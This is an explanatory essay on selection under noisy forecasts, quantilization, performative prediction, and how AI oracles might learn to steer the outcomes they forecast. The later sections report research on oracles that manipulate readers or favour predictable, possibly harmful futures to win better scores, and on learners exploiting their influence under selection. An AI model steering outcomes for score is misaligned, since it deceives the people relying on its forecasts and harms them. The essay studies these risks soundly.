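**Considering fewer plans** lowers the chosen plan's true value if the errors are normal, from 1.77 with 100 plans to 1.09 with ten. It helps only if the true value would otherwise start to fall as more plans are considered. Finding the number of plans at which the true value peaks requires knowing how a sample of plans actually turned out. Khalaf and colleagues use such a sample once, to choose *n* or to tune a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft rule beat plain best-of-*n* by about 10%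 once *n* reached around 50.

Soft selection had less impressive results in *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which used it to choose among 75 candidate actions for models that control robots. No single setting was best for both finishing the task and avoiding safety violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the method a "modest mitigation". Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, offer a variant of best-of-*n* that provably avoids the fall when success is measured by how often the chosen answer beats another in a direct comparison.

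To guard against extremal failure, the user can **penalise uncertainty** by subtracting more from a forecast when the oracle is less sure or the plan is less familiar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied such a penalty to best-of-*n*. Performance kept improving as *n* grew, whereas without the penalty it rose and then fell, as usual. The penalty does not affect the choice if it is the same for every plan, and it fails if the oracle is confidently wrong about strange plans. It also counts against original ideas, including good ones.

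**Pick at random from the top fraction.** Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed this rule, called quantilization, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. The user ranks a pool of ordinary plans by forecast, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. Any given plan is then at most 1/*q* times as likely to win as it would be in a random draw from the whole pool. So for any harm that the forecasts miss,

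expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of a random plan from the pool.

If ordinary plans do £1,000 of unforeseen harm on average, picking from the top 10% does at most £10,000 on average, however bad the forecasts are. Choosing the best of *n* randomly drawn plans has a similar guarantee, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because a plan can't be chosen unless it is drawn. The best of ten and the top 10% therefore have the same bound. Picking from the top 10% does slightly better in the worked example, but requires forecasting a larger pool.

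| Rule | True value with normal errors | True value if one forecast in 1,000 is garbage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Highest of 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| Highest of 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |
| Random pick from the top 10% of 10,000 | 1.24 | 1.23 |

The guarantee depends on how safe the plans in the pool are. If one ordinary plan in a thousand would bankrupt the company, as many as one in a hundred of the plans in the top 10% may do so. The guarantee also fails if the board keeps redrawing until it gets a plan it likes, which boards may well want to do.

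The user can **ask a second model** to forecast the winning plan. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its forecast is unbiased, because its errors played no part in choosing the plan. In the example with 100 plans, this forecast would average 1.77, and the user wouldn't need to know any variances. It would also immediately expose a garbage forecast of 500.

Choosing by the average of the two forecasts raises the winner's true value to about 2.05. But this uses the second forecast to pick the winner, so it is no longer an independent check. The winner's averaged forecast is about 3.07, roughly 1 above its true value, so some of the curse has returned.

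Independent errors are hard to get because many models learn from the same data. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model's forecast for the original winner averages about 3.2. This seems to confirm the first model's forecast of 3.55, although the plan is worth only 1.77. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned of "substantial correlation" between reward models. Before relying on a second oracle, the user should compare the two models' past errors on the same questions, especially the largest errors.

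## Releasing a forecast that people react to

Shrinkage and second opinions correct errors in a forecast when the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. They don't help a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run. Readers may empty their accounts when they see the number, so the true probability depends on which number the newspaper prints.

The reaction function *f* describes this dependence. If someone releases the forecast *p*, the true probability of the outcome becomes *f*(*p*). If nobody reacts, *f* is constant. It slopes upwards if a higher forecast makes the outcome more likely, as with bank runs, and downwards if people who hear the forecast try to prevent the outcome. A forecast *p* is correct after its release if *f*(*p*) = *p*, that is, if *p* is a fixed point of *f*.

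### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. They give its readers the reaction function

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast of 0% leads to an 8.1% chance of a run, and a forecast of 100% leads to a 94.6% chance. The forecast is correct when one of the brackets is zero, so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%.

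Suppose the newspaper doesn't know *f* and keeps correcting its forecast. It publishes 20%, finds that the chance of a run is now 15.8%, publishes that figure, and checks again. Its next forecasts are 12.9%, 11.3%, 10.6%, 10.2% and 10.1%, and they settle at 10%. If it starts at 70% instead, the next forecasts are 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and they eventually settle at 90%.

The slope of *f* at a fixed point shows whether updating will reach it. Close to the fixed point, each update multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope, so the error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1.

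| Fixed point | Slope of *f* | A forecast 1 point too high is next | Reached by updating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | about 0.4 points too high | Yes, from any start below 60% |
| 60% | 1.225 | about 1.2 points too high | No, unless it starts there exactly |
| 90% | 0.64 | about 0.6 points too high | Yes, from any start above 60% |

An oracle that knows *f* could skip the updating and solve *f*(*p*) = *p* directly, but it would then have three answers to choose from. (An oracle that chose its forecast to get the best expected Brier score would give none of them, and would forecast a run with certainty.)

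In this example, forecasts that aren't fixed points are also nearly right. The worst forecast between 10% and 90% is 30%, which produces a 24.6% chance of a run. Telling an error of that size from bad luck would require the records of roughly 250 similar banks, so a newspaper could publish almost any number in that range for years and seem well calibrated.

### When must a correct forecast exist?

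The two papers of 1954 showed that *f* has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. For a single probability, *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of *f* starts on or above the diagonal line where *f*(*p*) = *p* and ends on or below it. Without a jump, the graph has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to forecasts that divide probability among many outcomes.

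There is exactly one fixed point if *f* is also less steep than the diagonal everywhere, so that its slope stays between −*L* and *L* for some *L* below 1. Two fixed points *p* and *q* would have to satisfy

|*p* − *q*| = |*f*(*p*) − *f*(*q*)| ≤ *L*|*p* − *q*|,

which is possible only if they are the same point. Banach's fixed point theorem adds that updating then reaches the fixed point from any start. In the bank example the slope exceeds 1 only for forecasts between 30% and about 77%, and it never exceeds 1.25, but that is enough to allow three fixed points.

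A reaction function can fail Banach's condition and still have only one fixed point. If *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the only correct forecast is 50%, but a newspaper that starts at 30% will alternate between 30% and 70% forever. If it moves only halfway to the new figure each time, it reaches 50% in one step. Halfway steps don't help with the 60% forecast in the bank example, because they only reduce the multiplier from 1.225 to about 1.11, which is still above 1.

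### A forecast that can't be right

Reactions do jump when someone acts on a cut-off. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example about Covid. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, policy makers order social distancing, and few infections follow. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing, and many follow. So *f*(*p*) is 1 for forecasts up to 50% and 0 for higher ones, and the graph jumps over the diagonal without touching it. Any forecast will therefore be wrong, a predicament sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

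Making the cut-off less sharp brings back a correct forecast, but that forecast is not easy to find. Suppose the policy makers' cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because they will order distancing half the time. But the slope of *f* there is −10, so a forecaster who starts at 49% and keeps updating will say 60%, then alternate between 0% and 100%.

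The problem disappears if the forecaster gives one forecast with distancing and another without it. Boeken and colleagues also mention real Covid forecasters who predicted only a short way ahead, so that new public health measures would have little time to change the numbers.

### From one forecast to a trained model

A lender or a hospital uses one model for thousands of cases and retrains it when new data come in, rather than adjusting each forecast by hand. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the idea of a fixed point to such models in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that started this field of research. Loss(*a*, *b*) is the average loss of model *a* on the data people produce while model *b* is in use.

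- A model *s* is performatively stable if Loss(*s*, *s*) ≤ Loss(*a*, *s*) for every model *a*. No other model does better on the data that *s* produces, so retraining returns *s*.
- A model *o* is performatively optimal if Loss(*o*, *o*) ≤ Loss(*a*, *a*) for every model *a*. Here each model faces the data that it would itself produce.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single probability and a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The lender whose forecasts settled at 8% had therefore found a stable model, but a model that always forecast 0% would have scored better.

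The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, the true chance of heads might be 60% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is then 63.3%, which is exactly right. The optimal forecast is 70%, although it raises the true chance of heads to only 65%. Forecasting 70% makes the coin slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.232 to 0.230 despite the five-point error.

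A stable model is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model's owner can check for stability just by retraining the model on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that the model is optimal, the owner would have to work out how well every other model would have done on the data that other model would have produced.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

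ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

In this formula, ε measures how strongly people react. Moving the model's parameters by a distance *d* shifts the data by at most ε*d*. A small β means that the loss function's gradient changes smoothly, and a large γ means that the function curves steeply upwards on either side of its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ.

For a single probability with Brier loss, β and γ are equal, so this is the same as Banach's condition on the slope of *f*. The lender's ρ was one half, so its distance from 8% halved every month.

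Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. For instance, if the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, retraining can alternate forever between two extreme models, no matter how weakly people react.

The paper also proves a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. For a single probability with Brier loss, the limit is ε. For example, if a 100-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most one point, the stable and optimal forecasts are within a point of each other, and the difference hardly matters. For the lender, the limit is 50 points, which is too loose to be useful (the actual gap was 8).

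### What later work has relaxed

The original condition measures reactions relative to changes in a model's parameters. This is awkward for neural networks because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions.

Cut-offs are a harder problem, because they are common and rule out any condition of this kind. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

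Strong reactions can make stable forecasts hard to find even without jumps. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known fast general method. A stable model still exists in these cases, but any method that works by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This is a worst-case result for models with many parameters. With a single probability and a continuous *f*, a forecaster can find a stable forecast by publishing 50%, seeing whether the true chance is higher or lower, and continuing to halve the range.

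Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by having the forecaster draw a model at random for each new case. The models come from a learning method with "no regret", meaning that in the long run its average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model picked with hindsight. If the forecaster saves every model the method produces and draws from all of them, the mixture is close to stable however people react, even if their reactions change abruptly.

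One such method is to retrain on all past data, not only the latest batch. In the Covid example, a forecaster who starts at 0% and uses only the latest outcome will alternate between 0% and 100%. One who uses the average of all past outcomes will forecast 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57%, and gradually approach 50%.

This approach can require a great many models, each of which has to be released so that people can react to it. A social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) presents a method that needs far fewer releases. With this method, making the result ten times as precise adds a fixed number of releases, where previously it multiplied the total. Farina and Perdomo also show that averaging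 the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model if the conditions of the 2020 paper hold or if ρ is exactly 1.

The number of releases still grows with the number of parameters, and the proof applies only to a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The method therefore suits a credit formula with twenty inputs much better than a language model with billions of parameters.

### Accuracy is always possible, at a price

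In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Perdomo proved in 2025 that, in a certain sense, accurate forecasts are always possible, and that an efficient procedure can find them.

The sense of "accurate" is important here. Let *x* be what the forecaster knows about a case, *p* the forecast and *y* the outcome. A test is a function *c*(*x*, *p*) with values between −1 and 1. The forecaster passes a collection of tests, with tolerance *e*, if

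|average of *c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*)| ≤ *e* for every test *c* in the collection.

The test that always equals 1 checks only whether forecasts match outcomes on average, which was the only requirement in the 1954 papers. A test that equals 1 for pupils from one district and 0 for everyone else checks whether forecasts match outcomes on average in that district. Perdomo calls a forecaster who passes every test in the collection performatively multicalibrated.

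The theorem starts with an existing algorithm that can pass the tests even when an adversary picks the outcomes. The forecaster runs it for *n* rounds, releasing a forecast and observing the outcome each time, and saves the rule that the algorithm used in each round. After that, the forecaster picks one of the *n* saved rules at random for every new case. With probability at least 1 − δ, this passes every test with tolerance

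*R*(*n*)/*n* + 4√((log *K* + log(1/δ))/*n*),

where *K* is the number of tests and *R*(*n*) is the algorithm's own worst total error after *n* rounds. The reaction function can have any shape, jumps included. The theorem does require that outcomes lie in a limited range and that forecasts affect only the outcomes. It doesn't cover borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better forecast.

"Efficient" means that the procedure needs about as much data and computing time as it would if nobody reacted, which can still be a lot. For 100 tests and 95% confidence, one of the algorithms in the paper guarantees a tolerance of about 0.21 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.021 after a million. These are worst-case figures, so the tolerance may be smaller in practice. But a procedure that learns from thousands of repetitions is of little use for a public forecast of whether a particular war will break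 out.

A forecaster can also pass the tests without providing useful information, like the one described earlier that switches at random between 50% and slightly more. In the Covid example, such a forecaster's random choice of forecast would determine whether people distanced, so infections would surge half the time, as forecast.

In Perdomo's example, the event's true chance is always one point from the forecast. That forecaster is both performatively stable and multicalibrated for this event, yet its expected squared error is as large as any forecast could produce.

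Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must "actively steer the data". That follows if the aim is to make events predictable, but people who consult an oracle usually care which outcome they get.

### Accurate forecasts of a disaster

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study a game in which a forecast can be accurate without being good for people's welfare. In a version with 100 players, each has £100 and can pay £20 towards a shared flood defence. If at least 50 pay, everyone is safe. If fewer pay, there is a 40% chance that everyone loses their £100. An oracle publicly forecasts who will pay, and the players believe it.

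Paying is worthwhile only for a player who expects exactly 49 others to pay, since the defence then depends on their contribution. A forecast that nobody will pay is correct, because one player can't fund the defence alone. A forecast that names 50 people who will pay, and says that the rest won't, is also correct, but the players keep an average total of £9,000 after this forecast, compared with £6,000 after the first.

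If the oracle's owners retrain it for accuracy, each new forecast repeats what people did last time. If the first forecast is that 80 people will pay, everyone decides that the defence can do without them, and nobody pays. The next forecast is that nobody will pay, and it is correct from then on. Only a first forecast of exactly 50 payers, out of 101 possible numbers, avoids this result. Góis and colleagues prove that in large groups where everyone's choice affects everyone else, retraining almost always ends with no cooperation.

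Sometimes every accurate forecast leads to a bad outcome. In another of their examples, three people stand in a row, and each shares a defence with their immediate neighbours. Each defence needs two-thirds of its members to pay, so the two-person defences at the ends need both members to pay. All three defences succeed only if everyone pays, but the person in the middle would rather let the other two pay. The only accurate forecast is that nobody will pay. To save all three defences, the oracle would have to mislead the person in the middle, who would trust it less afterwards.

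The researchers also trained neural networks as forecasters for simulated networks of 20 people. Forecasters trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the defences needed only 20% or 30% of people to pay. Training for welfare produced more cooperation but less accurate forecasts.

The players in these models are strictly calculating, and the proof also assumes that they believe every forecast. Real people sometimes contribute without checking whether their contribution is decisive, so the collapse is probably less common outside the model. The example with 100 players still shows that training for accuracy can lead to a bad outcome when an equally accurate forecast would have led to a good one.

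### Choosing among correct forecasts

In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both exactly right and score equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. A regulator would want the newspaper to publish 10%, while an investor betting against the bank would prefer 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety in letting chance decide which fixed point an AI system reports. If the system reports only fixed points and its starting point determines which one, its forecasts are honest and it isn't selecting among them to serve any goal. This is a reasonable defence against an oracle with its own aims, but it doesn't protect the bank's depositors, who may get the 90% forecast because an old rumour happened to set the starting figure at 65%.

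Góis and colleagues describe a similar disagreement among philosophers. Some think forecasters should aim for stable, accurate predictions, while others think we should also judge a forecast by its effects, which brings moral values into the choice of model. Góis and colleagues argue that aiming only for accuracy isn't neutral either.

Someone who has to publish a forecast can ask the oracle for every forecast that would be correct once published, and what would follow from each. If there is only one and its consequences are acceptable, they can publish it. If there are several, a person accountable for the consequences should choose, and should avoid fixed points like the one at 60%, where a small misjudgement grows with every update. The list should stay private until that person has chosen, because the reaction function describes how readers respond to a single number, and they may respond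 quite differently to three.

Publishing nothing is also a choice, and sometimes the best one. But depositors may then act on someone else's forecast.

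## When the oracle scores better by steering the outcome

In the bank example, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be correct once the newspaper published it, with an expected Brier loss of 0.09 in each case. An oracle that always gave the best-scoring forecast would forecast a run with 100% certainty. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, so the forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, but its expected loss is only 0.054.

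To see how a wrong forecast can beat a correct one, take the earlier formula for the Brier loss and replace the fixed probability *q* with *f*(*p*), the probability after people have reacted:

expected loss = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The squared part measures the forecast's inaccuracy. The other part measures how unpredictable the event is, ranging from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. Unless people react to the forecast, the forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy. If they do react, the forecaster can also make the event more predictable, and giving up a little accuracy to do so may improve the score.

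| Forecast | Chance of a run | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

At the low end, the best-scoring forecast is about 3%. It understates the risk of a run but also reduces it, which is good for the bank. The Brier score doesn't depend on which outcome people want, though. The forecast of a certain run scores best overall only because these readers make a near-certain run slightly easier to produce than near-certain calm (94.6% against 91.9%). With slightly different readers, the reassuring forecast would have scored best.

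The newspaper might not notice the error for some time, either. A single bank that escaped a run would refute a forecast of 100%, but only about one bank in 18 or 19 would escape.

### Why predictable events pay better

Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem that the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007. For a yes-or-no event, it says that every proper scoring rule has the form

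*S*(*p*, *q*) = *G*(*p*) + *g*(*p*)(*q* − *p*).

Here *S* is the expected score for reporting *p* when the true probability is *q*, and higher is better. *G* is a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and *g* is its slope. For the Brier score (the Brier loss with a minus sign), *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) and *g*(*p*) = 2*p* − 1.

On a graph, reporting *p* means choosing the straight line that touches the bowl at *p*. The expected score is the height of that line at *q*. Each line lies below the bowl except where they touch, so if *q* is fixed, the best report is *q*, which earns *G*(*q*).

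A lie costs the forecaster the gap between the bowl and the line, and there is a gap only because the bowl curves. But a curved bowl can't have the same height everywhere, so honest reports of some probabilities earn more than honest reports of others. With the Brier score, honesty earns −0.25 on average for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The curvature that makes lying expensive therefore also makes predictable events pay better. (A lopsided rule may reward only one of the two certainties, which gives the forecaster a stake in that outcome.)

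Once *q* depends on the forecast, the slope of the expected score is

d*S*(*p*, *f*(*p*))/d*p* = *g*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *g*(*p*)*f*′(*p*).

The part containing *f*(*p*) − *p* pulls the forecast towards the truth. The part containing *f*′(*p*) is the steering pull, which exists only if people react to the forecast. At a correct forecast, the pull towards the truth is zero, but the steering pull usually isn't. In the bank example, the steering pull at 90% is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51, so the score keeps improving as the forecast rises from there to 100%.

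If the best forecast is strictly between 0 and 1, the two pulls cancel there, which means

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)*g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½). This explains the five-point error in the earlier example of the coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The slope of *f* was ¼ and the best-scoring forecast was 70%, which is 20 points above 50%, so the error was ¼ × 20 = 5 points.

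The logarithmic rule, another common choice, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 100% for an event that might not happen never scores best on average, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. In the bank example, though, the best-scoring forecast is still about 97%, which makes the chance of a run about 94%.

### How wrong is the best-scoring forecast?

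The best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly right. A correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can score best only if the incentive to steer is zero there, either because the reaction function is flat at that point or because the bowl-shaped curve of expected scores for correct forecasts is at its lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the chance of this is zero for a smooth reaction function drawn at random from a broad class.

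Even when only one forecast would be correct, the oracle can sometimes score better by giving a different one. Suppose the correct forecast is 60%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.9 points. A forecast of 100% makes the event 96% likely and has an expected loss of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast.

The same paper proves that, with the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most *L*/2, where *L* is the steepest slope of the reaction function. So if a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most one point, the error is at most five points.

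But a forecast can change the outcome a lot and still have a small error. In the 60% example, the forecast of 100% is only four points too high because it has raised the event's probability by 36 points. The paper's simulations of yes-or-no events show the same pattern. The largest errors grew as people reacted more strongly, until the slope reached ½, and shrank beyond that. An oracle with a very trusting audience could therefore steer outcomes a great deal and still look accurate.

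For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule that keeps *g* small compared with *g*′ at every forecast. If *g*(*p*) = e^(*Kp*), the formula above gives an error of *f*′(*p*)/*K*. To keep this within one point when *L* is 1, *K* has to be 100. The same misreport then lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, and they warn that an AI model trained with one may forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

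This rule's bowl also rises from left to right, so the highest correct forecast gets the best score. In the bank example, with *K* = 100, the best-scoring forecast is about 91.5%, and a run probably follows. Under the mirror image of the rule, the best-scoring forecast is about 9.4%. Whoever chooses between the two rules decides whether the oracle scores better by saving the bank or by ruining it, and might not realise it.

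With three or more possible outcomes, such as a bank's failure, survival or takeover, even extreme stakes can't rule out error. For any given strength of reaction to the forecast, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can prevent. When reactions are weak, this error grows at least in proportion to their strength.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. The best Brier forecast was off by 0.10 on average, and by more than 0.138 in a quarter of cases. In these simulations, announcing a different outcome as certain produced an unrelated set of true probabilities, which is more influence than most forecasts have. The results show that steering can easily produce errors of 5 or 10 points, but not how often it would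 do so with real audiences.

When similar cases recur, a more direct fix is to score the oracle on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast, *p*, and the true probability that the forecast produces, *f*(*p*), as Boeken and colleagues propose. The oracle then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. For a yes-or-no event, one such estimate is (*p* − *x*₁)(*p* − *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent outcomes that followed the same forecast. Its average is exactly (*p* − *f*(*p*))², so every correct forecast has an expected loss of zero. A lender could pair two similar borrowers who received the same forecast. A newspaper can't do this when forecasting whether a bank will survive the year, because there is only one outcome to observe.

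### The case that ordinary training is safe

All these results concern an oracle that gives the best-scoring forecast, but ordinary machine learning doesn't search for that forecast. In supervised learning, the model forecasts *p*, the outcome *x* arrives, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce (*p* − *x*)². The algorithm treats *x* as fixed and doesn't calculate how a different forecast would have changed it.

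The adjustment is proportional to *x* − *p*, which averages *f*(*p*) − *p*, the pull towards the truth without the steering pull. If the newspaper trained its oracle this way on many similar banks, starting from a forecast of 70%, the forecast would rise to about 90% and stay there, even though 100% would score better.

Repeated retraining also ends at or near correct forecasts under the conditions described earlier. A prediction market does too, in the model Oesterheld and colleagues use, if each trader's share of the market is small. They also prove that a no-regret learner's average error shrinks to zero if the rival forecasters it is compared with are scored on the outcomes that its own forecasts produced. The learner gains no advantage by making those outcomes easier to predict, because that reduces its rivals' errors too.

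The argument seems even stronger for an oracle trained entirely on past events. None of its forecasts affected those events, so its training never rewarded it for influencing anything.

### How steering could arise anyway

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a model can come to steer outcomes without anyone training it on the effects of its forecasts. Two of them, which came up earlier, are searching for the best-scoring forecast and generalising from historical data to a world where people read the forecasts. The other two are selection between models by something other than gradient descent, and training by a method that doesn't use gradients.

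**Search** is the most direct pathway. If a system compares possible forecasts by their expected scores, and its model of the world includes its readers, the comparison will account for their reactions. Its designers may have built in this search, or the system may have learned it during training.

The paper's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. In one group of patients, 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the death rate to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the oracle can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, so 90% of the patients die.

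Ordinary gradient training would instead move the forecast back and forth across the cut-off. The forecasts would match outcomes on average, so about 70% of patients would die. That is far worse than the 20% who would die if they all received extra care, but better than the result of optimising the score.

How a model will generalise from historical data is harder to assess. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree that these data don't reward a model for taking its own influence into account, but point out that they don't penalise it either, because they contain no case in which the model's forecast could have changed the outcome. The data probably include people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and a model might learn to reason in the same way.

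If such a model also chose forecasts for their accuracy, it would favour futures that are easy to predict. These needn't be good, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the oracle forecast catastrophe, but Hubinger and colleagues reply that the forecast future only has to look good to the people reading about it. A forecast can also bring about an outcome that nobody wants. If a trusted oracle forecasts a stock market crash, each shareholder does better by selling, even though they would all prefer that nobody sold.

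This argument depends on the model choosing forecasts for their accuracy, and Hubinger and colleagues say only that this is plausible. A model could instead report what it expects to happen, without comparing how different forecasts would score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that purely supervised training on historical data might produce such a model, and that its forecasts would be fixed points.

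Two of them, posting on the Alignment Forum as Rubi and Johannes, were less hopeful. They thought an oracle that ignored all the effects of its forecasts was unlikely to arise by default, and that one that considered each forecast separately was more plausible. Such an oracle would not give a forecast today to make next month's questions easier, but it could still steer the event it was forecasting. All of these are conjectures about how models generalise, and none of these authors tested them on a trained model.

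### Experiments with selection

Selection can produce steering even if no model searches for a better score. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an oracle on fifty banks each, all with the same reaction function as before. One version always forecasts 90% and the other always forecasts 100%. The 100% version will have the better Brier score about 78% of the time, and the developer will then keep it, although it is less accurate and causes more runs.

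In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this pathway in small experiments. In one, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. Such a guess makes the learner slightly less accurate now but improves its later accuracy by more.

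With ordinary gradient descent, learners almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. After that change, learners often made the dishonest guess, and they did so more in larger populations and with more frequent replacements.

In Krueger and colleagues' other simple test, a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. A learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learners to maximise only immediate reward, so the learners should always have defected, but population-based training again led many of them to cooperate.

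Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed this test even without selection between learners. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It seldom changed its action, so it had usually also cooperated in the round before, and its estimate of the value of cooperating included reward that the previous round's cooperation had produced. Restricting an oracle to immediate rewards therefore does not reliably stop it from sacrificing score now for an easier future.

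To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between parallel copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This brought the behaviour close to its normal level in both tests, though in one setting learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the audience faster towards a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak model might miss it.

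The models were very small, and the researchers designed the environments to make influence possible. The experiments are good evidence that the training method can determine whether a model exploits its influence, even when the score stays the same, but we can't infer from them how strong the effect would be in a large forecasting system.

### Do today's language models learn to steer?

The last pathway in *Joint Scoring Rules* is **training that isn't based on gradients**, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods, can also restore the incentive to steer the outcome. These methods try a forecast, observe its score, and make high-scoring forecasts more likely, even those that scored well by changing the outcome.

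This matters because developers now often train language-model forecasters by reinforcement learning. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes several systems that use a proper score, such as the Brier score, as the reward. Their training data protects most of them from learning to steer. *AlphaBet* (2026) and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) both used questions about events that had already happened, which a forecast cannot change.

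The same is true of *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which trained versions of one model, GPT-OSS-120b, with five different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. So the choice of rule affects a language model's forecasts even when the outcomes are fixed. An experiment in which forecasts could influence the outcomes would show whether different rules also lead to different kinds of steering.

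Some training already uses live events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects questions every evening about what will happen the next day. A model searches the web and gives a probability for each, and a day later the system updates the model using the outcomes. One example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F, which no forecast will change. But if a company trained a model this way on its customers' questions, after the customers had acted on the answers, the training would meet all the conditions for steering.

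Even then, the details of the training method would matter. Several of these systems use a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose it samples forecasts of 90% and 100% for the same bank, and the newspaper publishes one of them. Whichever it publishes, 90% has the better expected score, because both forecasts face the same outcome and neither gets credit for making it more predictable. If the method instead compared the published forecast's score with the average for other banks, 100% would do better. (*Joint Scoring Rules* bases its own safeguard on a similar comparison between forecasters.)

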